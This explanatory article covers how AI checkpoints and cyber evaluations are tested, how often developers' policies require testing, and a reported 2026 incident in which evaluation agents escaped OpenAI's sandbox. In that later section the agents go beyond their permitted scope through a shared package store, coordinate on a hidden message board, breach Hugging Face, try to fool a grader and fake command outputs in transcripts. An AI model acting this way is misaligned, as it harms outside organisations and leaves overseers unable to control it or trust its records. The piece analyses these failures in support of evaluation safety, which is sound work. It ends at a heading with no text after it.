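# Testing AI models during training and checking the test environment before cyber evaluations

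## What a training checkpoint and a cyber evaluation are

Developers of large AI models test them for dangerous abilities, including the ability to break into computer systems. Some developers test both the finished model shortly before release and versions saved during training, called checkpoints. In a cyber evaluation, which tests hacking ability, the model acts inside an artificial computer environment that its operators build to look like a real network and to stay separate from any real one. In 2026, several of these environments failed to stay separate, and models under test reached the systems of outside organisations.

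### How a checkpoint arises

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the training software gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The software repeats this over an enormous body of text for weeks or months. It periodically saves the current parameters to disk, partly so that engineers can restart from the last save if a machine fails. Each saved copy is a checkpoint. Engineers can load a checkpoint and test it much as they would test a finished model, although one from pretraining tends to continue a text rather than follow an instruction, and may need some extra training before it will attempt a task.

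Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program or filling in a spreadsheet, and software scores each attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. Because the procedure uses only the score, if an attempt scored well because the model copied an answer it should never have been able to see, copying becomes more likely too. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well in a way the task's designers did not intend. RL also produces checkpoints, and two of them a few weeks apart can differ as much in what the model tends to do as in what it can do.

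The main reason to test a version that no customer will ever use is that it is already in use. During RL, the model works with tools. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a single research environment that served both training and evaluation, and that gave the model a command line, a browser and a way to install software. A small number of OpenAI's staff also did internal work with a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI now wants to measure misbehaviour wherever its most capable models run, including at intermediate checkpoints. Testing early can also save money, because a developer who finds unwanted behaviour a third of the way through a run can change the tasks or go back to an earlier checkpoint before paying for the other two thirds.

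A pre-set criterion is a developer's written decision, made before a test, about which result will count and what action will follow. For example, if a checkpoint solves more than 40 of 100 hacking tasks, training might pause until the security team has reviewed who can access the parameters. Deciding this beforehand guards against arguing away a worrying result when a release date is near. Preregistration, which is used in other sciences, is a related practice. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, describes preregistration as good practice for AI evaluations, by which it means that evaluators document, review and approve their experiments before they start setting up the model for testing. Preregistration fixes the method in advance, and a pre-set criterion adds the action that will follow from the result.

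### One run of a cyber evaluation, from prompt to score

A cyber evaluation measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. A common format is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF, which human hackers also use for practice and competition. Somebody hides a piece of text, called the flag, on a machine, and the player has to break in and retrieve it. The example run below is invented, but real runs have the same parts.

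The task's designer invents a haulage firm, Farrow Freight, and builds its parcel-tracking server with two deliberate weaknesses. When the run begins, a program called the harness starts two containers, which are closed compartments that each behave like a separate computer. One is the model's workstation, stocked with ordinary security tools, and the other is the target, the tracking server. A private network joins the two and should connect to nothing else. The harness generates a random string, the flag, and stores it on the target in a file that only the administrator's account can open. It then sends the model a prompt describing the job as a test of Farrow Freight's security. The prompt gives the server's address and sets the task of retrieving the flag within two hours, without prescribing a method.

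A language model produces only text, so it acts through tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format that the harness carries out. The model's first call is a command to list the services running on the server. The harness runs the command on the workstation and returns the output, which the model uses to write its next call. The server has a website with a login page. A dozen calls later, the model has found an old backup file in a public folder, containing an employee's password. The password works, but the employee's account cannot open the flag file. After forty minutes of failed attempts, the model lists the server's scheduled jobs and finds a cleanup script that runs with the administrator's rights and that any employee can edit. It adds a line that copies the flag to a readable folder, waits for the script to run, reads the copy and submits the flag.

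The grader (whatever marks the attempt) compares the submitted string with the stored one. They match, so the run scores 1. The harness saves the transcript (the full record of the model's reasoning, its calls and the replies) and deletes both containers. Because the model may take a different path next time, the evaluators run the task ten times, and the model succeeds in six. They report the average over many such tasks as the model's score.

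The sandbox is everything that keeps the model's actions inside the test environment, from the containers to the rules on outgoing traffic. When the test uses a whole simulated network instead of a single target, evaluators call it a cyber range. People define "harness" in different ways. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of one researcher's complaint that nobody at a 2026 machine-learning conference explained the term in the same way. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, uses it broadly to cover all the controls, tooling, monitoring, workflows and infrastructure around a test. In the narrower sense, a harness is the software that gives the model its tools, passes messages, sets limits and keeps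 the record. This sense is more useful for tracing faults because it separates the harness from the sandbox and the targets.

Graders vary more than the Farrow Freight example suggests. CyberGym, a benchmark built on faults in real software, uses no flag. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) explains that the model must write an input that crashes the faulty version of a program but not the repaired one, and a server tries the input on both. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses a flag and then a second check. Each of its 898 tasks starts from a known weakness in real software, which the model has to turn into a working attack on a separate machine. A correct flag proves that the model got in, but not that it used the weakness under test, so another AI model reads the transcript and judges that. When the researchers compared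 two such judges with human experts on 58 attempts, one agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

Scores also depend on elicitation, which is the effort evaluators make to bring out what a model can do, through better prompts, more tools, more time or extra training. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit from two hours to six, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing, having stalled at about 15 successes within the first half hour. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from the same company, was still adding successes well past the two-hour mark. A two-hour test therefore measures Opus 4.6 about right but underestimates Mythos Preview, and an evaluator who ran only that test could not tell whether more time would raise a model's score. The problem is worse for a checkpoint, because nobody has yet had time to learn how to get the best out of it.

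### Why evaluators switch the misuse filters off

Developers surround their released models with classifiers, separate programs that read requests and answers and block apparent attempts at misuse. These filters also block cyber evaluations if they are left on. With the filters off, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited the intended weakness in 120 of the ExploitGym tasks. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters stopped every attempt, 88% of them before the model had made a single tool call. The resulting score of zero reflects the filters, so it would not help a developer judge what could happen if a thief copied the parameters or a user found a wording that got past the filters.

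Models still refuse some tasks with the filters off because of their training. GPT-5.4 declined 36 of the tasks under those conditions. The Claude models in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) likewise ran without classifiers but with their safety training intact. Evaluators can hardly rely on that training for protection, though, because the prompt tells the model to attack something, and nobody knows how a new checkpoint will handle that instruction in a confusing situation. Telling the model in the prompt to stay within bounds is useful, but it doesn't force the model to comply. The Australian guidance, which covers tests with safeguards reduced or disabled, warns against relying solely on prompts or on the model's built-in safeguards. The test environment therefore has to contain the model. Anthropic writes that testing without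 the usual safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

A useful test environment is hard to contain because it has openings. Models need software packages to work with, and OpenAI's containers got theirs through an internal store that many runs shared. The UK's AI Security Institute gave its agents (models working with tools towards a goal) internet access, because a real attacker would have it. Since an incident of its own, the institute has broadened its idea of containment. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists live monitoring of runs and a rethink of the tests themselves, along with tighter limits on internet access.

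### Two questions, and four ways for an environment to be wrong

A cyber evaluation of a checkpoint raises the question of whether the developer should keep training the model or let anyone use it. It also raises the questions of whether the test is safe to run and whether its score means what the evaluators think it means.

A conclusion about the model can be no more reliable than the test behind it. Under the criterion that pauses training when a checkpoint solves more than 40 of 100 tasks, broken tasks can prevent a pause that should happen. If 30 tasks are broken, a checkpoint that can solve half of all working tasks will score 35, and training will continue. If every task worked, it would score 50 and training would pause. The model's abilities also affect whether the test is safe. This month's checkpoint may escape a sandbox that contained last year's model, so evaluators cannot establish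 once and for all that a test is safe.

NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge." Guidance from NAAIMES six months later advises small trial runs to catch faults before the full run. But it formally excludes tests of agents, which include most serious cyber evaluations, and refers readers elsewhere for sandbox design.

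A test environment can accidentally give the model access to real systems. For example, a technician might forget to close the connection she used to install the tools, and the model, scanning for more machines, might reach a hospital's booking system. This could harm outsiders who never agreed to take part. It also makes the score less reliable, because a model with outside access can search for the answer.

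A cyber evaluation can contain unsolvable tasks. Suppose Farrow Freight's cleanup script fails to install, leaving no path to the flag, and every model scores 0. Evaluators may not notice, because every model can also score 0 on a task that is solvable but very hard. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks may be impossible, because they don't have a known working attack for every task. Unsolvable tasks make the score understate a model's ability, and a persistent model that has run out of legitimate routes has only illegitimate ones left to try. Such tasks can still be useful if evaluators know they are unsolvable. In a later assessment of its models' behaviour in the incidents, Anthropic reports that its pre-release tests now include a CTF with no permitted solution, to find out whether a model will go out of bounds.

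A model may also be able to pass without the skill that the test should measure, for example if the designer left a copy of the flag in a log file on the model's own workstation. NAAIMES lists the usual forms: looking up answers online, removing the checks that an attempt fails, and finding solution files left behind. ExploitGym reports a milder, real case in which GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the weakness under test in only 120 of those attempts. In many of the other 90, it probably exploited a different weakness, which is also a skill, and the researchers treat this as an important finding in its own right. The flag count alone would still have overstated the ability being tested by 75%.

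Finally, the environment can misinform the model about its situation. For example, operators might state in the prompt that every machine within reach belongs to the exercise when one of them is the company's own mail server. Anthropic found this fault in its own tests, where prompts wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. Ranges are deliberately realistic, so a convincing target is not clear evidence to the model that it has left the exercise. This also makes the transcript hard to interpret, because if a model attacks a real server after being told that nothing real is within reach, the attack alone does not show whether it would have held back had it been told the truth.

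## Rules for how often to test a model during training

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (September 2023), the first document of its kind from an AI company, Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", even in the middle of a training run, and at least every three months. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published that December, OpenAI promised to test before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled or researchers had made a major algorithmic breakthrough.

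### What effective compute measures

Compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is a poor guide to ability when comparing models from different years, because researchers keep finding methods that get more out of the same compute. Effective compute corrects for this. Anthropic defined it in 2023 as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements in training technique. If a team uses twice as much compute as it did for its last model, and also finds a method that is twice as efficient, the new model has four times the effective compute of the old one, which is enough to require a test under Anthropic's rule.

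Engineers can't measure effective compute directly, so they infer it from performance. Anthropic initially suggested tracking a measure such as cross-entropy loss, the model's error when it predicts text held back from training. Engineers can plot how loss fell as compute rose in earlier models, then use that curve to estimate how much compute the old training method would have needed to reach the new model's loss.

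The definition changed a year later. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), an increase of K means that a pretrained model has improved on relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would have with K times the training compute. Anthropic planned to measure this on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, and called the method an open research question. A fourfold increase is therefore an estimate, and two teams using different datasets could disagree about whether a checkpoint has reached it.

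### How large the safety margin has to be

Suppose a developer's last model used an amount P of effective compute, the new run will reach 64P, and the model becomes dangerous at 20P, which nobody knows in advance. If the developer tests at every fourfold increase, it tests at 4P, 16P and 64P. The 16P checkpoint passes, and the developer discovers the danger at 64P, when the run is over. If effective compute grew at a steady rate, the model was dangerous for the last 69% of the run. If the developer tested at every doubling instead, it would discover the danger at 32P, which is still 60% more effective compute than the 20P at which the model became dangerous.

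Shorter intervals reduce the overshoot, but a developer who waits for a dangerous result will nearly always get it after the model has become dangerous. Anthropic therefore set its alarm threshold below the dangerous level of ability. If the threshold is the ability expected at 5P, the 4P checkpoint falls below it and the 16P checkpoint exceeds it, before the model reaches the dangerous level at 20P.

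This works for any interval. Suppose each test comes at k times the compute of the one before, and the danger point is at compute D. Any test at or before D/k is followed by another at or before D, so some test always falls between D/k and D. An alarm set at the ability expected at D/k, or lower, will trip by that test. The safety margin must therefore be at least a factor of k, which is four if tests come at every fourfold increase in compute and two if they come at every doubling.

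Anthropic aimed for a margin of six with its interval of four, and the extra margin leaves time to run the tests. If a model becomes dangerous at effective compute D, an alarm set at D/6 trips at the next scheduled test, which comes before two thirds of D, so effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before reaching D. In a steady run that would reach D on day 90, the alarm trips by day 60, and training can continue while the evaluators work. A wide margin also causes early alarms. If D is 20P, a sixfold margin sets the alarm at 3.3P, and the 4P checkpoint trips it even though the model could safely have trained to nearly five times that amount.

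The 2023 policy also set out what Anthropic would do if a model reached a trigger, an early case of pre-set criteria. One trigger was a 50% success rate on a list of tasks that tested whether a model could survive and copy itself without human help. If a model reached a trigger and the stronger security measures were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause training and investigate. If the tests proved too cautious, it would write new ones and amend the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the dangerous level of capability, training would stay paused until the protections were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the parameters and consider deleting them.

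OpenAI's beta framework graded each kind of risk from low to critical. If a model's risk was still "critical" with protections in place, OpenAI could continue only work that made the model safer. One way for a model to reach "critical" in cybersecurity was to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity, across all software, without human help.

### Where ability and compute part ways

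An alarm set at "the ability expected at 5P" is reliable only if ability rises predictably with effective compute. Reinforcement learning (RL) and better tools make ability harder to predict from compute. Suppose the 4P checkpoint passes its test, and then a few weeks of RL and a better harness raise the model to the ability expected at 20P. The model is now dangerous, although training is still far from the next compute mark. The 2024 definition would miss this change because it measures improvement in a pretrained model.

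Anthropic knew about this gap and included a three-month interval in its rule to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In 2024 the company explained that it measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. The 2023 policy had also treated a model as having reached a capability threshold if further training and tooling, at less than 1% of the total training cost, could get it there.

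The gap has since grown. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI's experience in 2026 showed that a model's behaviour can also worsen within a single RL run. There are only rough guesses of how much progress comes from sources other than compute. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* puts it at about half of all progress over five years, counting everything from training algorithms to prompting. If that means compute and everything else contributed equal factors, a fourfold rise in raw compute goes with a sixteenfold rise in overall ability, measured on the same scale. A developer who counted only raw compute would then need a margin of sixteen instead of four.

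Poor elicitation can also hide abilities a model already has, and this is a particular risk with checkpoints. In 2023, Anthropic planned to reduce that risk by fine-tuning checkpoints before testing them, and warned that performance in the middle of a run may not rise in proportion to compute. In the example, the alarm is set at 5P and the decisive test is at 16P. If poor elicitation makes the 16P checkpoint perform like a model with less than a third of its effective compute, it passes and is not tested again until 64P.

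In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post criticising the company's 2024 policy, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote that there had been "significant under-elicitation" in the company's testing. The employee added that the models were so far below the thresholds that the risk of crossing them was low even with better elicitation. That reasoning does not apply to a developer whose models are near a threshold.

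### The case for testing more often as a run advances

When a model is tested each time its effective compute grows by a fixed factor, the gaps between tests get longer if compute is added at a steady rate. In a 64-day run that adds the same amount of effective compute each day, testing at every fourfold increase after day 1 puts tests on days 4, 16 and 64. The longest gap comes last, when the model is most capable.

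Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, argued for the reverse a few weeks before Anthropic published its policy. He reasoned that the effects of better algorithms or datasets are harder to predict than those of more compute, which developers can at least measure exactly. Loss is easy to track, and some developers already did so during training. But loss tends to improve early, while useful and dangerous abilities can appear late and suddenly, so developers who watch only the loss may miss them.

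Hillebrandt proposed that developers first try a new method with little compute, for example 10^19 arithmetic operations. If the small model already beats the previous best model, a large jump lies ahead and training should stop. In the full run, automatic tests would come at exponentially shorter intervals after 10^22 operations. The run would stop automatically if scores jumped suddenly or if early results suggested that the model would far surpass the best existing one.

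Testing more often takes more resources and makes a false alarm more likely. The table shows three testing intervals for the run that becomes dangerous at 20P. It assumes that the alarm has no safety margin and that each test of a harmless checkpoint has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Test at every | Tests up to 64P | Danger found at | Chance of a false alarm first |
|---|---|---|---|
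| fourfold increase | 3 | 64P | 10% |
| doubling | 6 | 32P | 19% |
| 25% increase | 18 | 22.7P | 49% |

Real checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so their errors tend to repeat and the last column somewhat overstates the problem. Hillebrandt also recognised the problem and wanted developers to decide in advance how unlikely a jump must be before it counts. Concentrating tests where they matter also helps. A developer who first tests at 4P and then at every 25% increase finds the danger at 23.8P with 13 tests instead of 18.

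In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods. Anthropic aimed to complete a full assessment and the decision based on it in about a month. At that pace, 18 consecutive assessments would take about a year and a half.

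This is a good argument against running the most thorough tests very often, but a weak one against running quick tests often. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for testing in stages, with a simple multiple-choice test first and harder work only for models that did well on it. The 2024 version formally required a comprehensive assessment only if a preliminary one showed that a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through full testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice among the forum's member companies, reports that automated tests are quick but give an incomplete picture, while studies with human experts take longer but provide better evidence of real risk. OpenAI gave its faster pace of improvement as its reason for building evaluations that could run more often.

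In a two-stage scheme, developers run the more intensive test only if the simpler one flags the model. If the simpler test misses a dangerous model, they also skip the test that might have caught it. Developers should therefore set the first test to flag models too readily and accept the extra work.

### From compute intervals to reports

Anthropic loosened more than its testing schedule in 2024. It dropped the sixfold margin because, it said, the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. It also stopped naming the decisive tests in advance, because the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Staff would instead have to make a case that the model was far enough from each threshold. Both reasons have some merit, but the arithmetic above shows that a fourfold interval with no margin guarantees nothing, and uncertainty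 about the right margin is a reason to choose a larger one.

Some safeguards took its place. If a model scored just below a threshold, the executive responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step. Evaluators also had to forecast informally how much the results would improve with further training before the next round of tests. And if an existing model needed stronger security than Anthropic could yet provide, the company would monitor its next model during pretraining and pause once that model became as capable as the existing one. Critics still found the timing vague. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that Anthropic would only "routinely" check whether six months had passed or a fourfold increase had occurred, and asked for a commitment to full testing at least every six months.

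The 2024 version set no threshold for hacking ability. Anthropic listed it among the abilities that needed further study, and promised specialised tests before or after a model's release.

The version of the 2026 policy that took effect in July contains no compute interval. Anthropic now commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's public models and any internal models that could pose much greater risks than earlier ones, through misaligned behaviour or by automating research. Any model that does large-scale research with full autonomy is automatically included. If Anthropic determines between reports that a model in internal use poses such risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The company says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It also won't promise unconditionally to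 pause, because if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

The deadlines in these rules run from when a model goes into use or when Anthropic judges it to be risky, and neither has to happen during training. A checkpoint that acts only inside its RL environment is not yet in use, so the reporting duties do not clearly apply to it, even though it may already be running commands and installing software. The 30-day rule also allows a riskier model to be used inside the company for a month before the public sees any analysis. Anthropic may well test its checkpoints far more often than these rules require, but the policy no longer requires testing at any stated interval.

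OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) also bases its rule for development on what a model can do. A model that reaches "critical" ability needs safeguards while it is still in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This strict requirement takes effect only if somebody tests the model at the right time.

### What the law and other developers require

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, surveyed twelve company policies. It found that nine addressed how often to evaluate models and eight set conditions for halting development. The survey predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, so these counts include the older Anthropic rules.

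The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is the closest thing to a public rule on how often to test a model during training. Signing it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers should run lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life, including during development. Each developer defines its own trigger points, which can depend on time, training compute or the stage of development, so a fourfold increase in compute, a doubling or a calendar date could all qualify. According to METR's survey, signatories must also define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This is useful during training because developers always have a higher level to test for, but the code does not specify how far below that level they should set a warning threshold.

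California's Senate Bill 53 gives developers more discretion. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, and must comply with it. A voluntary testing interval becomes binding once a company includes it in its framework, which gives companies a reason not to specify one.

The Frontier Model Forum's account suggests that a testing schedule should depend on the kind of ability at stake, the planned increase in model size, and whether the developer could reverse a deployment that went wrong. By those standards, developers should run hacking evaluations early in a large training run, since nobody can undo the theft of a model's parameters or a break-in at another company.

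### Waiting before a new model helps to build the next

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a different kind of timing rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to make future models more capable. Safety, alignment and security work is exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he compared the pause, meant to keep AI-driven AI research from speeding up without human supervision, to a control rod that slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

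Amodei wants the law to set a longer period, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build the next ones, and a qualified agency could extend this. Safety work would again be exempt. Companies would also have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and regulators could block training that posed an unacceptable risk. The essay proposes no values for the thresholds.

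A wait like this gives evaluators time to test a finished model before it influences its successor. Two weeks is shorter than Anthropic's earlier standard of about a month for a full assessment, while 60 to 90 days would leave time to repeat a test that went wrong. Neither period helps with a model that becomes dangerous halfway through training, because both begin when training ends, and Amodei's proposed assessment at the start of training comes too early. A legal rule that covered the middle of training would also need to specify how often to test.

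Outsiders also have no way to check the 14-day wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by a software developer, points out that Anthropic decides where safety work ends and capabilities work begins. The same experiment on a new model could count as either. Amodei has proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, with access much like an employee's. This would partly answer the objection, because the evaluators could see which jobs the new model was running during the two weeks.

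## OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluations of July 2026

In July 2026, agents attempting the hacking benchmark ExploitGym escaped OpenAI's research environment, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face's production systems. Testing schedules and waiting periods are based on the assumption that a dangerous model can be tested safely, which was false in this case. About 95% of the agents involved ran on OpenAI's internal research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

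### The environment OpenAI intended

ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. Wang and colleagues drew 520 of its tasks from ordinary programs such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 from V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For each task, the model receives the software's source code, a description of the weakness and an input that triggers it. By default, the designers withhold the patch that later fixed the weakness, to keep the conditions realistic.

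OpenAI's technical report describes how the company tried to let models install software safely. Each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the container's network connections from outside it. OpenAI intended agents in different runs to have no contact with each other. The runs shared a package store, Artifactory, a commercial product that OpenAI hosted itself. Artifactory fetched packages from public registries and kept copies, so containers did not have to contact the internet. Until July, many runs also shared a login.

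### No direct access, but a path

In its first account of the incident, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated". A week later it added that the environment had not given the models direct internet access. That was true, but it described only the container. Artifactory was connected to the internet because it needed to fetch packages. An agent that can make Artifactory fetch whatever the agent chooses has internet access, regardless of the rules on its own container.

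An engineer can check for direct access by trying to open an outside address from inside the container. To rule out indirect access as well, she has to list everything the container can reach, then everything those systems can reach, and so on, and show that no chain leads outside. If a container connects to ten services and each of those connects to ten more systems, she has to examine 110 connections. She also has to allow for services that do things their makers never intended.

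On July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a shared service that had permission to contact the internet. OpenAI now calls such routes "transitive" paths.

### From the first alert to the last

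Some agents had already improvised a message board in Artifactory during training that spring. On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator rights over it. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to systematic probing of its research network. Responders traced the probing to the ExploitGym run and found agents using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

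The alarm had worked, and the responders had correctly identified the run and the service within about a day. But OpenAI had no rule for what to do next, and agents kept their administrator rights for another week. Developers set criteria in advance for a model's scores, and a similar rule for the environment could have been as simple as stopping the run if an agent acts outside its sandbox.

Late on July 4, the volume of agent activity made Artifactory unavailable. Staff repairing it on July 5 found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs of a full compromise, so they took the service offline. A rebuilt copy began handling traffic about five and a half hours after they opened a security incident. OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the flawed function that had given agents administrator rights, and restricted the kinds of request that agents could send. The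 rebuild had the side effect of erasing the message board, but the leaders of the response did not yet understand what the board meant.

OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. An agent reached a public bug-tracking site through the rebuilt Artifactory just after midnight UTC on July 8, about three hours after the earliest runs that outside investigators later studied. By the end of that day, agents had a new message board. On July 9 they took over a poorly protected application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base. On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins exposed in a public dataset.

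The breach of Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. Agents ran their own commands on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked machines) in under 13 hours. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier's (2026) *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

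Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI realized that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI system carried out from start to finish. The next day, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert about unusual use of Artifactory credentials led OpenAI to its agents. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, but still saw no connection with Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on OpenAI's talk at the security conference Black Hat to describe how the company discovered the connection. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because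 the attacker had used them.

Agents therefore had a way onto the internet for more than eleven days before OpenAI stopped them. OpenAI had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these evaluations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI tuned its monitoring while reviewing the incident.

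OpenAI admits that it missed earlier warnings. In late May, a team at the company had seen cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a summary published the same day it wrote that they "should have".

### What a check before July 7 would have had to cover

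OpenAI writes that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox before the incident but doesn't explain how. By July 7 it had reason to think that one attack no longer worked. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory had also failed on July 6. But neither result is much evidence about whether an untried attack would work. Willison (2026) notes that the release notes for a later version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. Repairing one flaw left several others for the agents to find.

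A more useful check would have examined the service's connections rather than individual flaws. Agents had just taken over Artifactory completely, so the obvious question was what they could reach if they did it again. To find out, engineers can log in to the Artifactory machine as an administrator and try to open an outside web page, which doesn't require discovering a new flaw. If the page opens, every container that can reach Artifactory is potentially one flaw away from the internet. OpenAI could then have loaded the packages in advance and disconnected the service, although some tasks would have failed when an agent needed a package that nobody had foreseen.

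Contact between runs needed a separate check. The investigators found that agents could post messages using only the permissions needed to install packages, so removing the shared login did not stop them. In a simple test, one run leaves a mark everywhere it can write, and an engineer looks for those marks from inside a second run. Any mark the engineer finds shows a place where agents could leave each other messages. This check would matter even in a perfectly sealed environment, because a benchmark score should measure what one agent can do alone.

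An engineer probing a boundary for a day is also a much weaker test than tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. OpenAI could have rehearsed the evaluation using the same model, with Artifactory connected to a dummy server that recorded any contact instead of to the real internet. The agents in the actual evaluation got out within hours, so a one-day rehearsal at a similar scale would probably have exposed the problem. The rehearsal needed the same model because the research model had trained while the earlier message board existed and may have learned to look for one. A rehearsal with an older model could have passed simply because that model had not learned to do this.

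OpenAI could have tested its response in the same way. Someone would make a harmless but forbidden connection from inside a run, without telling the on-call staff, and time how long the run continued. Such a drill in June might have shown that the staff could recognise an escape and still let the run continue.

All this would have delayed the evaluations by days, perhaps weeks. Although OpenAI did not know on July 7 what its agents would do next, it knew that agents had held administrator rights over a shared service for more than a week. That was enough reason to treat another escape as likely and to keep the evaluations paused until somebody had established what agents could reach through a compromised Artifactory.

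### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

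About 1,200 agents communicated on the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These were a small share of all the agents in the evaluations. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. Many had noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and a few refused for that reason.

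The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, and 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents soon worked out a general way to get the flag for any task without attacking the target. A shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), reports that this happened within four hours.

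The agents could have submitted those flags at once and scored full marks. They held back because they had read in the published paper about ExploitGym's second check, an AI judge that reads the transcript, and expected it to disqualify them. They spent days trying to fool the judge, but OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not include it, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have raised their scores.

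Some of that effort went into falsifying records. Agents faked command outputs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those the investigators had. All the cases they found were small, obvious trials. OpenAI says in its technical report that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different records. Even so, evaluators can't assume that a transcript is accurate when the agent has broken out of its container, so a check of the environment should include where the harness keeps its records and what can write to them.

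The investigators describe the limits of their investigation at length. They could not read most of the material themselves and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents in the material. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in cases they mark in the text. Their remit excluded OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The public therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's account of the environment's failures and of the decisions of June 27 and July 7.

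### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

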